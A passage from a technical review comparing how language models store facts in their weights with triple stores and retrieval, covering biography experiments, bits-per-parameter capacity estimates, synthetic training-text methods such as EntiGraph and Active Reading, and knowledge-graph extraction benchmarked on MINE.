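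The cause is the directional knowledge described earlier. The biographies begin with the name, so training never requires the model to predict a name from a date. Repeating the name later probably did not help because the model could copy it from the first sentence. Accuracy improved only when the researchers rewrote the biographies so that some attributes came before the first mention of the name.

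A triple store answers the same question with an index on the object, which is a sorted list of every value with pointers to the rows that contain it. For (?, born on, October 2, 1996), the software looks up the date and returns the subjects of the matching rows. There are 100,000 people and 67,200 possible dates, an average of 1.5 people per date, so the store may return more than one name. A second lookup for the birth city usually leaves one. Software can build this index at any time after extraction without rereading the documents. To give a model's weights the same ability, someone has to rewrite the text before training and decide in advance which attributes people will search by. For searches by attribute, these results support Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion that language models "cannot be used as databases".

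The researchers also tested GPT-4 on reversed questions in 2023. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. This tests recitation, and nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-4 was trained on, so it is weaker evidence than the biographies. Given a Bible verse, GPT-4 could find the previous one by writing out the verse number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. This works because Bible texts on the web print the numbers both before and after the verses.

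Models also struggled with questions that asked for part of a fact or a conclusion drawn from it. A model could give Anya's full date of birth but fail to give the year alone, because in training the year always came after the month and day. After fine-tuning on 10,000 people, a model judged whether someone's birth month was an even number with 75.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. If the model wrote the month first, accuracy was 94.2%. Current models often reason in writing before they answer, which should remove much of this weakness. With a triple store, a short program can look up the date and do the calculation.

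### How many bits a parameter holds

The model that scored 9.7% had ample capacity to store the facts. A fact with *n* equally likely values carries log₂ *n* bits of information, and a birth date has 200 × 12 × 28 = 67,200 possible values, or about 16.0 bits. The birth city adds 7.6 bits, the university 8.2, the major 6.6, the employer 8.0 and the person's pronoun 1, assuming two possible pronouns. The employer's city adds nothing because the employer determines it. The total is about 47.6 bits per person.

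Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, used this kind of count to measure how much a model had stored. For a model with *P* parameters that has read about *N* people, they divide the stored bits by the number of parameters:

$$R = \frac{N\log_2\dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N\log_2\dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P}$$

Here *N*₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), *S*₀ is the number of attribute combinations, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the model's average losses on names and attributes. A model that has learned everything has *p*₂ = 0, but it still cannot tell which person a new biography will be about, so *p*₁ = ln *N*, where *N* is the number of people. For 100,000 people, each name then adds log₂(160,000,000 / 100,000), or about 10.6 bits. With the attributes included, the total is 58.2 bits per person, or 5.8 million bits in all.

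Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 10 million people. Models that saw each fact 1,000 times could store about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, the figure fell to about 1 bit. Models that saw 1,000 different versions of a biography stored slightly more knowledge than models that saw one version 1,000 times, because the models that saw one version also used some of their capacity to store its wording.

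Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure by a different method. They trained small GPT-type models on strings of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, so any improvement in prediction has to come from memory. A string of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They calculated how much a trained model had stored by subtracting the bits it still needed to encode the strings from the strings' total. As the data grew, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This figure measures recitation, so it is best read as an upper limit on the facts a model can use in answers.

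The table applies these estimates to the 5.8 million bits.

| Conditions | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed for 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 1.6 million |
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 2.9 million |
| Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 5.8 million |
| Biographies, 100 exposures, with seven times as much useless text | 0.05 | 116 million |

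The 124-million-parameter model saw each biography 540 times and was at least 20 times larger than it needed to be, so its failure on the questions was not due to lack of space.

The last row comes from an experiment that mixed the biographies with "junk" text about other invented people. This cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20 with 100 exposures, but only by a factor of 1.3 with 1,000. Starting each useful text with a special token, much as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss at 100 exposures to a factor of 2. Real pretraining mixes rare facts with much other text, so the 2-bit figure is probably too high for those facts.

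A triple store for the same people would hold 600,000 triples, which take 7.2 megabytes if each subject, relation and object is a four-byte number, plus the text of the names. At 2 bits per parameter, the smallest model that could hold the facts would take about 2.9 megabytes with each parameter rounded to 8 bits. This rounding did not reduce capacity in Allen-Zhu and Li's tests. The weights therefore store the facts compactly, but the model needs about 1,000 exposures to each fact, while the triple store needs only one successful extraction.

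### Later tests and larger models

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues repeated the biography experiment in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), using models with 44 million to 400 million parameters. They tested the models on sentences whose wording had not been used for the same person in training, and confirmed that shuffling the sentences was crucial and some variety in wording was also necessary.

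They also found that the models learned in three stages. The models quickly learned which values are common, then made no progress for a long time before starting to learn facts about individuals. The length of the middle stage was almost proportional to the number of people. During it, the models developed the internal connections that carry information from a person's name to the position where the model must give the answer. This stage was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, which partly explains why the celebrities in the earlier experiment made facts about everyone else easier to retrieve. It may not explain the full effect, because Zucchet and colleagues generated a new biography each time a person appeared, while Allen-Zhu and Li gave each less famous person only one.

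When Zucchet and colleagues continued training the models on new people, accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies only partly prevented this. As soon as the models learned facts about the people in their training text, they also began giving confident wrong answers about people they had never read about.

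There is less evidence from full-size models. Allen-Zhu and Li report that a later study by Jiang and colleagues confirmed their results on the pretrained 7-billion-parameter version of Llama. They also found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 still failed on simple reversed questions in May 2024. Zweiger and colleagues' experiment on SQuAD passages also fits the finding about rewording, since their model improved much more when it trained on statements derived from the passage as well as the passage itself.

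The capacity figures have not been tested at full size. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much less optimistic estimate, that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data. The two estimates cover different collections and amounts of training, so they do not directly contradict each other. The 7-billion-parameter estimate assumes about 1,000 exposures to each fact, but a document that a model is meant to learn usually states a fact only once or twice. The researchers in the next section increased the exposures by having a language model write many new texts about each document.

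## Training on text written about the documents (EntiGraph and Active Reading)

Several research groups have had a language model write a large amount of new text about a set of documents, so that each fact is repeated many times in varied wording, and have then trained a model on that text. Researchers usually compare newer methods with two examples of this approach, EntiGraph and Active Reading. Some of the experiments also compare weights with RAG more fairly than the T5 tests did, because the trained model and the RAG system use the same documents.

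### How EntiGraph writes its training text

Yang's doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), describes EntiGraph, which a group at Stanford University first published in 2024. The method has two steps.

1. A language model reads a document and lists its entities, which can be people and places or abstract ideas.
2. Software picks two or three of the entities, and the model writes about how they are related in the document. The software then repeats this with other combinations.

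For the invented article about Marta Oliveira, the list might contain Marta Oliveira, Porto, Lisbon and Navarq. A text about Porto and Navarq would probably explain that the firm's founder was born in Porto, which a reader would otherwise have to infer from two facts. A text about Navarq and Oliveira might begin with the firm and so state the fact in reverse order. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so the model can write many texts without reusing a combination.

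Finding entities is also an early step in building a triple store, and Yang compares the method to filling in a knowledge graph. But EntiGraph uses the entities only as prompts for writing and keeps no searchable store. At test time the model has only its weights.

### Results on long articles

The Stanford researchers tested the method on QuALITY, a set of 4,609 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. The question writers assumed that readers would have the article in front of them, so the researchers added its title and author to every question.

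GPT-4 wrote 455 million tokens about the articles, 350 times the length of the originals. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on this text twice, mixing in general text so that the model would keep its other abilities.

| System | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no further training | 39.49 |
| Llama 3 8B trained on EntiGraph's text | 56.22 |
| Llama 3 8B with RAG | 60.35 |
| Llama 3 8B trained on EntiGraph's text, with RAG | 62.60 |
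| GPT-4 without the article | 51.30 |
| GPT-4 with the whole article | 86.09 |

RAG raised the original model's score by 20.9 points, and training on EntiGraph's text raised it by 16.7, or 80% as much. This comparison makes training look better than it should, because the 8-billion-parameter model made poor use of the retrieved documents. For 99.63% of the questions, the top eight search results included a passage from the right article, though not necessarily the passage with the answer. The model still answered only 60.35% correctly, far below GPT-4 when given the whole article. Combining training with RAG worked better than either alone, so the weights held something that the model did not get from the retrieved passages.

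Training on the original articles alone lowered the model's score. Yang suggests that the narrow range of text damaged the model's general command of English and gave it too few versions of each fact. Training on repeated paraphrases of the articles improved the score slowly, and the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens. With EntiGraph, accuracy kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text, so each doubling added a similar number of points.

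GPT-4 might have passed on knowledge that was not in the articles. To check, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much weaker model, write 334 million tokens instead. Accuracy was lower but rose at the same rate and ended above GPT-4's closed-book score.

The researchers also checked 150 of GPT-4's sentences by hand. About half expressed an interpretation, and the articles supported 94.4% of the others. The model trains on the unsupported sentences too, so its weights can pick up some of GPT-4's errors.

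The trained model could also use its knowledge in longer answers. After some training in following instructions, it could summarise articles when given only their titles and authors. When the researchers asked for longer summaries, it included more of an article's main points and only slightly more false claims. A model trained on the original articles added false claims but few main points.

### Why the gains should level off

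Yang offers a simplified mathematical model of why EntiGraph's text helps even though it adds no information to the documents. Yang assumes that the documents mention *V* entities and state a relation for each ordered pair with probability *p* = λ/*V*, so each entity has about λ stated relations. Yang also assumes that the language model memorises the pairs in its training text and infers nothing else.

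At each step, EntiGraph picks a pair at random. If a chain of stated relations leads from one entity to the other, EntiGraph writes out the chain, and the language model memorises the link from the starting entity to every other entity on it. After *t* steps, the share of all pairs that the language model has memorised is approximately

$$\mathrm{Acc}_t \approx p + C\left(1-\sum_{k}\mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

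Here *C* is the share of pairs that a chain connects. The formula sorts these pairs into groups, where group *k* contains a fraction μ(*k*) of them and the language model learns the pairs in that group at rate *a*ₖ. The share of pairs the model has learned grows linearly at first, then with the logarithm of *t*, and levels off when the model has learned every connected pair.

For large collections, *C* = (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = e^{λ(ρ−1)}. With two stated relations per entity, *C* is about 0.63. No chain connects the other 37% of pairs, so a model can't learn them from any amount of text written about these documents. The formula closely fits the QuALITY scores, but it has enough adjustable values that a good fit is weak evidence for the mechanism.

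### Active Reading

EntiGraph gives the writing model the same kind of task for every document. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), the model chooses the tasks. It first reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as putting events on a timeline, linking a new fact to familiar ones or making up questions. It then applies each strategy to the document, and the results become training text.

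The researchers, most of them at Meta, used two versions of the first stage. The general version asks for strategies that would help someone learn everything in the document. The task-specific version tells the model it is preparing for a particular test, such as a trivia competition, and has it write questions covering the whole document and then a study strategy for each one.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the documents behind two sets of questions:

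- **SimpleWikiQA** has 3,449 questions from SimpleQA, a collection of short questions about obscure facts that its makers chose because models found them hard. Each question in the subset has a Wikipedia article as a source.
- **FinanceBench** has 10,231 questions about companies' financial reports. Some ask only for information stated in a report, while others require calculation or logical reasoning.

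For each method, a model wrote about 4 billion words. During training the researchers mixed in 10% general text, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

| Llama 3.1 8B after training on | SimpleWikiQA (%) | FinanceBench, stated information (%) | FinanceBench, all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| The documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
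| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, task-specific | 66.3 | 61.5 | 25.2 |
| **Given the gold context instead** | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 90.6 | 92.5 | 57.4 |

On SimpleWikiQA, the smaller model did as well from its weights as its untrained version did when given the right article. But the 70-billion-parameter model answered 90.6% of the questions from the same articles, so the articles contained far more answers than the smaller model could recall or find. On FinanceBench, even the smaller model did worse from its weights than from the documents, by about 18 points on both measures.

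The SimpleWikiQA articles were also not new to the model. Lin and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because every major model was pretrained on its contents several times. Some of the gain may therefore come from making half-learned facts easier to recall. The QuALITY articles are a better test of new material, since even GPT-4 had learned little about them.

Active Reading's advantage does not seem to come from covering more facts. For 100 questions, Lin and colleagues checked whether the generated text contained the answer. With 75 pieces of text per document, every method's text contained the answers to most questions. The generated questions and answers covered the most, but training on them gave a score 18 points below task-specific Active Reading. They also repeated the same phrases much more often, and Lin and colleagues suspect that variety explains the difference. Using a larger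 model to write the text did not help. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.3% after training on its own text and 62.3% after training on text from a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Adding more documents

The SimpleWikiQA articles make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added training text on other articles, first 4 and then 16 times as many, the model's score on the original questions fell substantially, much as BART's ability to recite fell when the number of passages grew.

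They remedied this by raising the learning rate and mixing in much more general text. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, went from 0.00001 to 0.0003. They suspected that small steps left too little of the network free to learn new facts. They added the general text because larger steps also damaged what the model had learned before.

To test the remedy, the researchers trained for 5,000 steps on the SimpleWikiQA text and mixed in varying amounts of other text, always half Active Reading text about the rest of Wikipedia and half general text. The SimpleWikiQA text made up 80% of the smallest mix and 2.5% of the largest, which ran for 200,000 steps, or about 840 billion tokens.

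The model's scores fell in the intermediate mixes and recovered in the larger ones, although the number of steps on the relevant text stayed the same. One of the weaker versions answered "geoffrey hinton" when asked who won the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. According to the same article, Hinton won it in a different year, so the model had learned something from the article but attached the wrong name to the year. Lin and colleagues do not know why general text helps. It may restore an ability the model needs to answer questions, or make the weights easier to change.

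They then applied Active Reading to all of Wikipedia, generating a trillion tokens about 6 million articles, or roughly 170,000 tokens per article. They mixed these with a trillion tokens of general text and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the mixture four times, for a total of 8 trillion tokens. They call the resulting model WikiExpert.

| Model | Parameters | SimpleQA (%) | Natural Questions (%) | TriviaQA (%) |
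|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 7.3 | 29.0 | 64.3 |
| WikiExpert | 8 billion | 23.5 | 31.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 17.1 | 41.5 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 24.9 | 40.0 | 82.9 |

WikiExpert came close to a 2024 model more than 80 times its size on obscure facts, but it gained much less on ordinary questions. It also became worse at other tasks, falling from 54.4% to 48.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 48.0% to 39.4% on MBPP, a set of programming problems.

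WikiExpert's 23.5% is also far below the 66.3% that the same base model reached after training on only the relevant articles, although the question sets are not identical. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model of this size can store all the knowledge in English Wikipedia. If the estimate is right, even 8 trillion tokens of training used only part of that capacity.

### Seven fixed prompts

Much simpler instructions can work about as well. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same seven prompts for every document. The prompts ask for key concepts, a mind map, implications, difficult questions with answers, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation. They compared their method with earlier ones on QuALITY and on 200 SQuAD passages with 974 test questions.

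| Training text | SQuAD, Qwen2.5-7B (%) | QuALITY, Llama 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 39.3 |
| Paraphrases | 86.9 | – |
| Generated questions and answers | 89.6 | 52.3 |
| Method of Zweiger and colleagues | 74.2 | – |
| Active Reading (general) | 90.3 | 51.8 |
| EntiGraph | – | 56.2 |
| SPA | 91.3 | 57.0 |

The EntiGraph score comes from the original experiment, in which GPT-4 wrote the text. For the other QuALITY rows, the researchers used gpt-oss-120b, a cheaper open model that wrote worse questions and answers for this purpose than GPT-4 did. EntiGraph's lead over Active Reading may therefore come partly from the model that wrote its text.

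Qwen2.5-7B answered 91.4% of the SQuAD questions with the passages available, so training closed almost all of the gap to open-book answering. The same model reached at most 47.0% in earlier experiments by Zweiger and colleagues. Most of the difference comes from the amount of text, since for SPA the model wrote 120 million tokens, about 4,000 times the length of the passages.

Zweiger and colleagues' method scored best with only a few texts per passage, but the other methods overtook it as the number grew. It gained less from additional texts because reinforcement learning had trained the model that wrote them to produce very similar texts each time.

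SQuAD answers are short phrases from short passages, and training could put more than 90% of them into the weights. Many QuALITY questions depend on understanding a long story, and no method exceeded 57% accuracy on them.

### Extracting facts first

Texts about a whole document tend to leave out minor names, table rows and exact dates. In *AFCS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent (2026) tried to prevent this by extracting the facts before generating any text. They extracted 312.7 million facts from 6.7 million Wikipedia articles. A model then wrote summaries, paraphrases, continuations and questions for selected facts, and each text had to include its fact.

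The facts can include conditions, negative statements and whole clauses, and need not be triples. To measure the difference, the researchers also produced training text from strict triples and from an adapted version of EntiGraph. For each method, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens and tested it on SimpleQA and on PopQA, a set of questions made from Wikidata triples.

| Training text written from | SimpleQA (%) | PopQA (%) |
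|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.63 | 23.06 |
| Whole paragraphs | 4.52 | 26.35 |
| Strict triples, with their source text | 3.85 | 25.10 |
| Pairs of entities (EntiGraph, adapted) | 3.91 | 23.53 |
| Facts in any form | 5.63 | 29.80 |

Text written from triples stated fewer of the articles' facts than text written from facts in any form. For facts in lists and tables, the shares were 53.5% and 82.3%. This suggests that the triple format excludes much of what an article contains, although here the omissions affected the weights through the training text.

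The gains were largest for little-known subjects. On PopQA questions whose subjects have fewer than 100 Wikipedia page views a month, the score rose from 25.1% to 38.2%. For subjects with more than 10,000 views, it did not improve.

The researchers could also have used the extracted facts as a store and searched it for the answers, which would have tested a store and a model's weights on the same articles. They did not do so, and they state that they made no comparison with retrieval. On 500 articles that they checked, the extractor found 87.6% of the facts, and 94.1% of its output was correct.

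### Blogs, textbooks and background reading

The experiments so far don't show what kind of text a model learns from best when the amount is fixed. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* with 36 documents published after the models' training data cutoff: 12 computer science papers, 12 opinions from US appeal courts and 12 medical case reports. A language model rewrote each one as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a page of questions and answers. In every version of the experiment, the models trained on the same number of tokens about the documents.

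The table shows results for OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, in the setup closest to real pretraining. The factual questions ask for something a document states, and the inference questions require combining statements. Both are multiple choice.

| Text about the documents | Factual questions (%) | Inference questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 41.3 |
| The documents, repeated | 37.2 | 42.1 |
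| The documents and nine paraphrases | 37.5 | 41.7 |
| The same, plus blogs, textbooks and Q&A pages | 40.3 | 49.2 |
| Blogs, textbooks and Q&A pages only | 42.3 | 50.9 |

The model that never saw the documents scored highest, even on factual questions whose answers are phrases from those documents. The blogs, textbooks and Q&A pages contained these phrases less often than the originals or the paraphrases. However, a model trained only on the documents gave a higher probability than this model did to the correct endings of sentences close to the original wording. Reciting the documents and answering questions about them thus benefited from different training text, as in the experiments of Kirchenbauer and colleagues.

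The benefit of varied text grew with model size, and a model with 1 billion parameters gained little. All the gains were modest compared with those on SQuAD, probably because each document appeared in only 100 training steps.

Lee and colleagues also added texts about a document's wider subject. Background texts were the papers or court opinions that the document cites. Prerequisite texts were generated textbook chapters on ideas that the document takes for granted. Both kinds helped when the model lacked the prior knowledge it needed. In a triple store, such texts would add rows but would not make the document's own facts easier to look up.

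A model can also choose which passages to train on. In *Autolearn*, Choi (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model find passages it predicted poorly, write questions and answers about them, check these against its existing knowledge, and train on those that passed. The chance of stating a correct new fact rose from 6% to 54%. This looks like a best case, since answers improved clearly on only five of 21 questions about new facts, got worse on three and did not change significantly on 13.

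The test had only 60 passages, and 20 of them contained invented falsehoods. The false passages were as surprising to the model as the true new ones, and 13 of the 19 false passages it could check passed every question, compared with 14 of the 20 true ones. A model that studies on its own may therefore learn errors along with facts, and an error in the weights is harder to find and remove than a false row in a triple store.

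### Documents in small adapters

With LoRA, engineers can train a separate set of additions to a model's weights, called an adapter, for each group of documents. In *Data Quality over Capacity*, Figuerola Hurtado (2026) did this with a small version of Google's Gemma 4 and compared the result with retrieval. The table gives the scores on 2,009 questions about 15 documents.

| System | Known answers recalled (%) |
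|---|---|
| Gemma 4 without the documents | about 0 |
| Gemma 4 with the five best passages from a keyword search | 58.9 |
| Gemma 4 with the gold context | 65.6 |
| Gemma 4 with the adapter, without the documents | 84.2 |

Here the weights beat even perfect retrieval, but the test favoured them. For each fact, a stronger language model wrote eight training questions and two test questions, so the adapter's training covered every tested fact in different words. The scoring program also gave higher scores to short answers in the style of the training data. Figuerola Hurtado acknowledges the scoring bias and notes that each result comes from a single training run.

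The quality of the training questions mattered more than the size of the adapter, as long as the adapter was large enough. Limiting answers to one to six words and removing trivia raised recall from 55.6% to 84.2%. Some of this gain may come from easier test questions, because short answers are easier to reproduce. Adding EntiGraph-style text made no clear difference.

Larger collections needed larger adapters. A 413-megabyte adapter recalled 71.1% of the answers for 25 documents and 50.0% for 50. Doubling the adapter's size raised the score for 50 documents to 64.0%. For 99 documents, a 1.65-gigabyte adapter reached 61.6%, and 68.4% after the older training questions were improved. That adapter is more than 200 times the size of the triple store calculated earlier for 100,000 invented people, a size that excludes the text of their names.

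Weights can also be useful together with retrieval. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) tests this on questions that need two separate sentences. A keyword search that returned three sentences succeeded on 86% of the questions, and on 68% after the researchers added 200,000 distractors. A model with the facts written into its weights answered 96% when given only one of the two sentences, because it could supply the other fact from its weights. Earlier analyses cited in *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) found that knowledge in adapters and knowledge in the input largely complement each other.

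If each subject has a separate adapter, software has to choose the right one for every question. The adapters in *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026) came from parts of a knowledge graph, and the question alone was not enough to choose the right adapter.

### The cost in generated text

| Experiment | Documents | Text generated about them |
|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph on QuALITY | 265 articles and short books | 455 million tokens |
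| SPA on SQuAD | 200 passages | 120 million tokens |
| Active Reading on SimpleWikiQA | about 0.1% of Wikipedia | 4 billion words |
| AFCS | 6.7 million Wikipedia articles | 19.3 billion tokens |
| WikiExpert | 6 million Wikipedia articles | 1 trillion tokens |

The amount of generated text per document varies widely. AFCS used about 2,900 tokens per article, and its 7-billion-parameter model gained 2 points on SimpleQA. WikiExpert used almost 60 times as much per article and gained 16 points, though from a different base model. SPA needed about 600,000 tokens for each short SQuAD passage to match open-book answering. Building a triple store also requires a model to process every document, but a few passes are usually enough. AFCS had already done this before generating any training text.

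The text only has to be generated once, while RAG has to search and read passages for every question. Lin and colleagues add that RAG needs more storage and memory and takes longer to answer, and that a model may be able to connect facts in its weights that a simple search would not bring together. They did not run a RAG system but used the gold-context scores as an estimate, because good RAG systems reportedly come close to those scores on these benchmarks. On that basis, they conclude that a "substantial gap" remains between closed-book answers and what RAG can achieve.

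## How much of an article survives as triples (KGGen and MINE)

The methods in the last section generate thousands of words about each document to put it into weights. A triple store needs far less generated text, but it keeps only what the extractor writes down. *KGGen* (Mo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced an extractor built around a large language model and a test called MINE (Measure of Information in Nodes and Edges), which checks how many of an article's facts its triples contain. The extractor kept about two thirds of the facts. Later extractors have kept up to 96%, but most of the facts in MINE are of the kind that triples store well.

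### How KGGen extracts and merges triples

KGGen uses one language model, GPT-4o in the original experiments, for nearly every step from sentence to triple, whereas the extractors of the 2010s used a separate tool for each step.

1. **Extraction.** The model reads the text and lists its entities. In a second call, it receives the text and this list and writes triples, with one to three words for each relation.
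2. **Aggregation.** Ordinary software converts everything to lower case and combines the triples from all the texts into one graph, in which entities are the nodes and relations are the links.
3. **Clustering.** The model merges entities that mean the same, then does the same for relations.

In the clustering stage, the model searches the full list of entities for one group that share a meaning, such as the singular and plural of a word or two close synonyms. A second model call checks the group. If it passes, the model chooses a single name for the group, and the software removes its members from the list. This repeats until several attempts in a row fail. The model then goes through the remaining entities in batches and decides whether any belong to an existing group.

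One graph had separate nodes for "vulnerabilities", "vulnerable" and "weaknesses", which Mo and colleagues say should be one node. Merging them lets a single lookup find all the facts attached to them, but it can erase a distinction in the article. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that KGGen sometimes merges too much or too little.

A model cannot read the whole list of entities once a graph becomes large. *SocraticKG* (Choi, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the merging step, in which software first groups the names by similarity into sets of at most 128, and the model then compares each name with its 16 most likely matches.

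### The MINE test

1. A language model writes 100 articles of about 1,000 words each, on subjects from history and art to ethics and psychology.
2. A model draws 15 facts from each article, and the researchers check by hand that the article states them.
3. The extractor builds a separate graph from each article.
4. For each fact, software finds the nodes whose names are closest in meaning to it and collects everything within two links of them.
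5. A model compares the fact with the collected triples and marks it 1 if they contain the information and 0 if they do not.

The score is the share of facts marked 1. MINE does not use the article after step 3, so it is a closed-book test of the triples.

Mo and colleagues compared KGGen with two other extractors. OpenIE, released by Stanford University in 2015, uses grammar to split sentences into clauses and turns the clauses into triples. GraphRAG, from Microsoft, has a language model extract entities and relationships, groups closely connected entities into communities, and writes a summary of each community. The summaries help it answer broad questions about a whole collection of documents, such as what the main themes are.

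KGGen scored 66.07%, GraphRAG 47.80% and OpenIE 29.84%, or about 10, 7 and 4.5 facts out of 15. Many of OpenIE's nodes were long, incoherent phrases, and words such as "it" and "are" were among its most connected nodes. GraphRAG produced very few nodes. When Choi and colleagues reran the extractors with GPT-4o, GraphRAG's graphs averaged 11 nodes per article and KGGen's averaged 33.

Step 4 is easy with graphs this small. Choi and colleagues started from the eight closest nodes, a quarter of an average KGGen graph, and everything within two links of those nodes may cover much of the rest. MINE therefore tests whether the extractor recorded a fact, but not whether software could find it in a store built from thousands of articles.

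### A model as both setter and marker

Language models wrote the articles, chose the facts, extracted the triples and graded the results. Mo and colleagues checked the facts by hand but do not report doing the same for the grades.

The choice of facts favours triples because the prompt specifies "basic, single pieces of information" that describe how one object relates to another, which is close to the definition of a triple. Reasons and exceptions are less likely to be among the 15 facts.

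The marking can also be generous. An article on cryptocurrencies contains the fact "Decentralization provides users with more control over their funds in cryptocurrencies." KGGen stored (cryptocurrencies, are, decentralized) and (cryptocurrencies, provide control over, funds), and the marker accepted these. But neither triple states that the control comes from decentralization, or that users have more of it. The marker may have supplied the connection itself, since language models learn a lot about such general subjects in training. Marking each fact against triples from an unrelated article would show how often this happens, but Mo and colleagues report no such test.

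MINE also doesn't penalize false or long triples. *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (2026) points out that an extractor could score well by copying whole sentences into its node names.

To test how far a model's ratings can be trusted, Chen and colleagues had five experts and GPT-4.1 rate 249 triples from articles on children's mental well-being on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4.1 exactly matched the experts' rating 81% of the time. Agreement was 91% on whether the triples covered everything in the text, 86% on relevance, and 67% on accuracy. Some of the disagreements may have been by a single point.

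A model that marks full answers may reward length. *Fusing Knowledge and Language* (Chaudhary, Soni and colleagues, 2025) compared triples from GraphRAG, from OpenIE (part of Stanford's CoreNLP) and from hand-written rules for the language-processing library spaCy. Language models used the triples to answer 50 questions about ten short documents. GPT-4 gave these answers average marks of 4.17 to 4.66 out of 5, but gave the dataset's own correct answers only 3.71. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute this to the generated answers being longer and "fancier". The generated answers scored poorly on word overlap with the correct answers, with an F1 out of 100 of 22.6 for GraphRAG, 17.1 for spaCy and 16.0 for OpenIE, and none of the three methods produced an exact match.

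Their other test used the opening of Shakespeare's *All's Well That Ends Well*. A human expert gave GraphRAG's answers 4.46, spaCy's 4.25 and OpenIE's 4.00, although OpenIE had extracted many more triples than spaCy. This is weak evidence because all four questions were about Helena and Bertram's relationship, which a language model could describe without any triples.

### Extractors that do not start with a list of entities

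Chen and colleagues scored 83% on MINE with GPT-4o, using the published marking code and settings. KGGen scored 66% with the same model and 73% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the marking was the same, the two GPT-4o scores differ mainly because of the extraction method.

Their extractor reads three sentences at a time, with the previous three as context, and writes triples without first listing entities. The prompt includes an instruction to replace expressions such as "this association" with what they refer to, so a node can be a long phrase that names an association, the two things it connects and the child's age at each measurement. Long phrases preserve detail but rarely match one another, which is one reason the graphs of Chen and colleagues were so fragmented.

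The model then reconnects the pieces in two further steps, splitting compound nodes ("perinatal, child, and family variables" becomes three) and linking specific nodes to general ones. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this raised the share of nodes in the largest connected cluster from 16% to 73%. With GPT-5.4, which rarely split or generalised nodes, the share rose only from 0.4% to 2%.

SocraticKG, the method of Choi and colleagues, first turns the article into questions and answers. Its prompt tells the model to consider who, what, when, where, why and how for each statement, and to write question-answer pairs that make sense without the article. The model then extracts triples from each pair, and KGGen's newer merging step combines the triples. The table gives MINE scores in percent for several extraction methods.

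| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Triples per article (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG | 59.7 | 49.3 | 52.3 | 16 |
| KGGen | 56.7 | 66.4 | 69.1 | 64 |
| Triples directly from the text | 66.5 | 78.1 | 86.8 | 44 |
| SocraticKG, general questions | 67.1 | 83.5 | 94.6 | 105 |
| SocraticKG, who/what/when/where/why/how | 73.4 | 89.3 | 96.3 | 148 |

KGGen did worse than a single prompt that asked for triples directly, even though both used the same merging step. Choi and colleagues attribute this to KGGen's list of entities, because a fact is lost if the model leaves one of its entities off the list. They tested this by running KGGen's extraction on SocraticKG's questions and answers. With GPT-4o, it scored 76.9%, compared with 89.3% when the model extracted triples without a list.

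SocraticKG's graphs are also much larger. With Claude Sonnet 4, it stored 148 triples for an article of about 1,000 words, which gives the marker more material to search for support for a fact. Five people checked every triple that Qwen2.5-7B had extracted from three of the articles. They found support in the article for 84% of SocraticKG's triples, 84% of KGGen's and 86% of those extracted directly. About one triple in six was therefore unsupported for each method, and each unsupported triple in a store could lead to a wrong answer.

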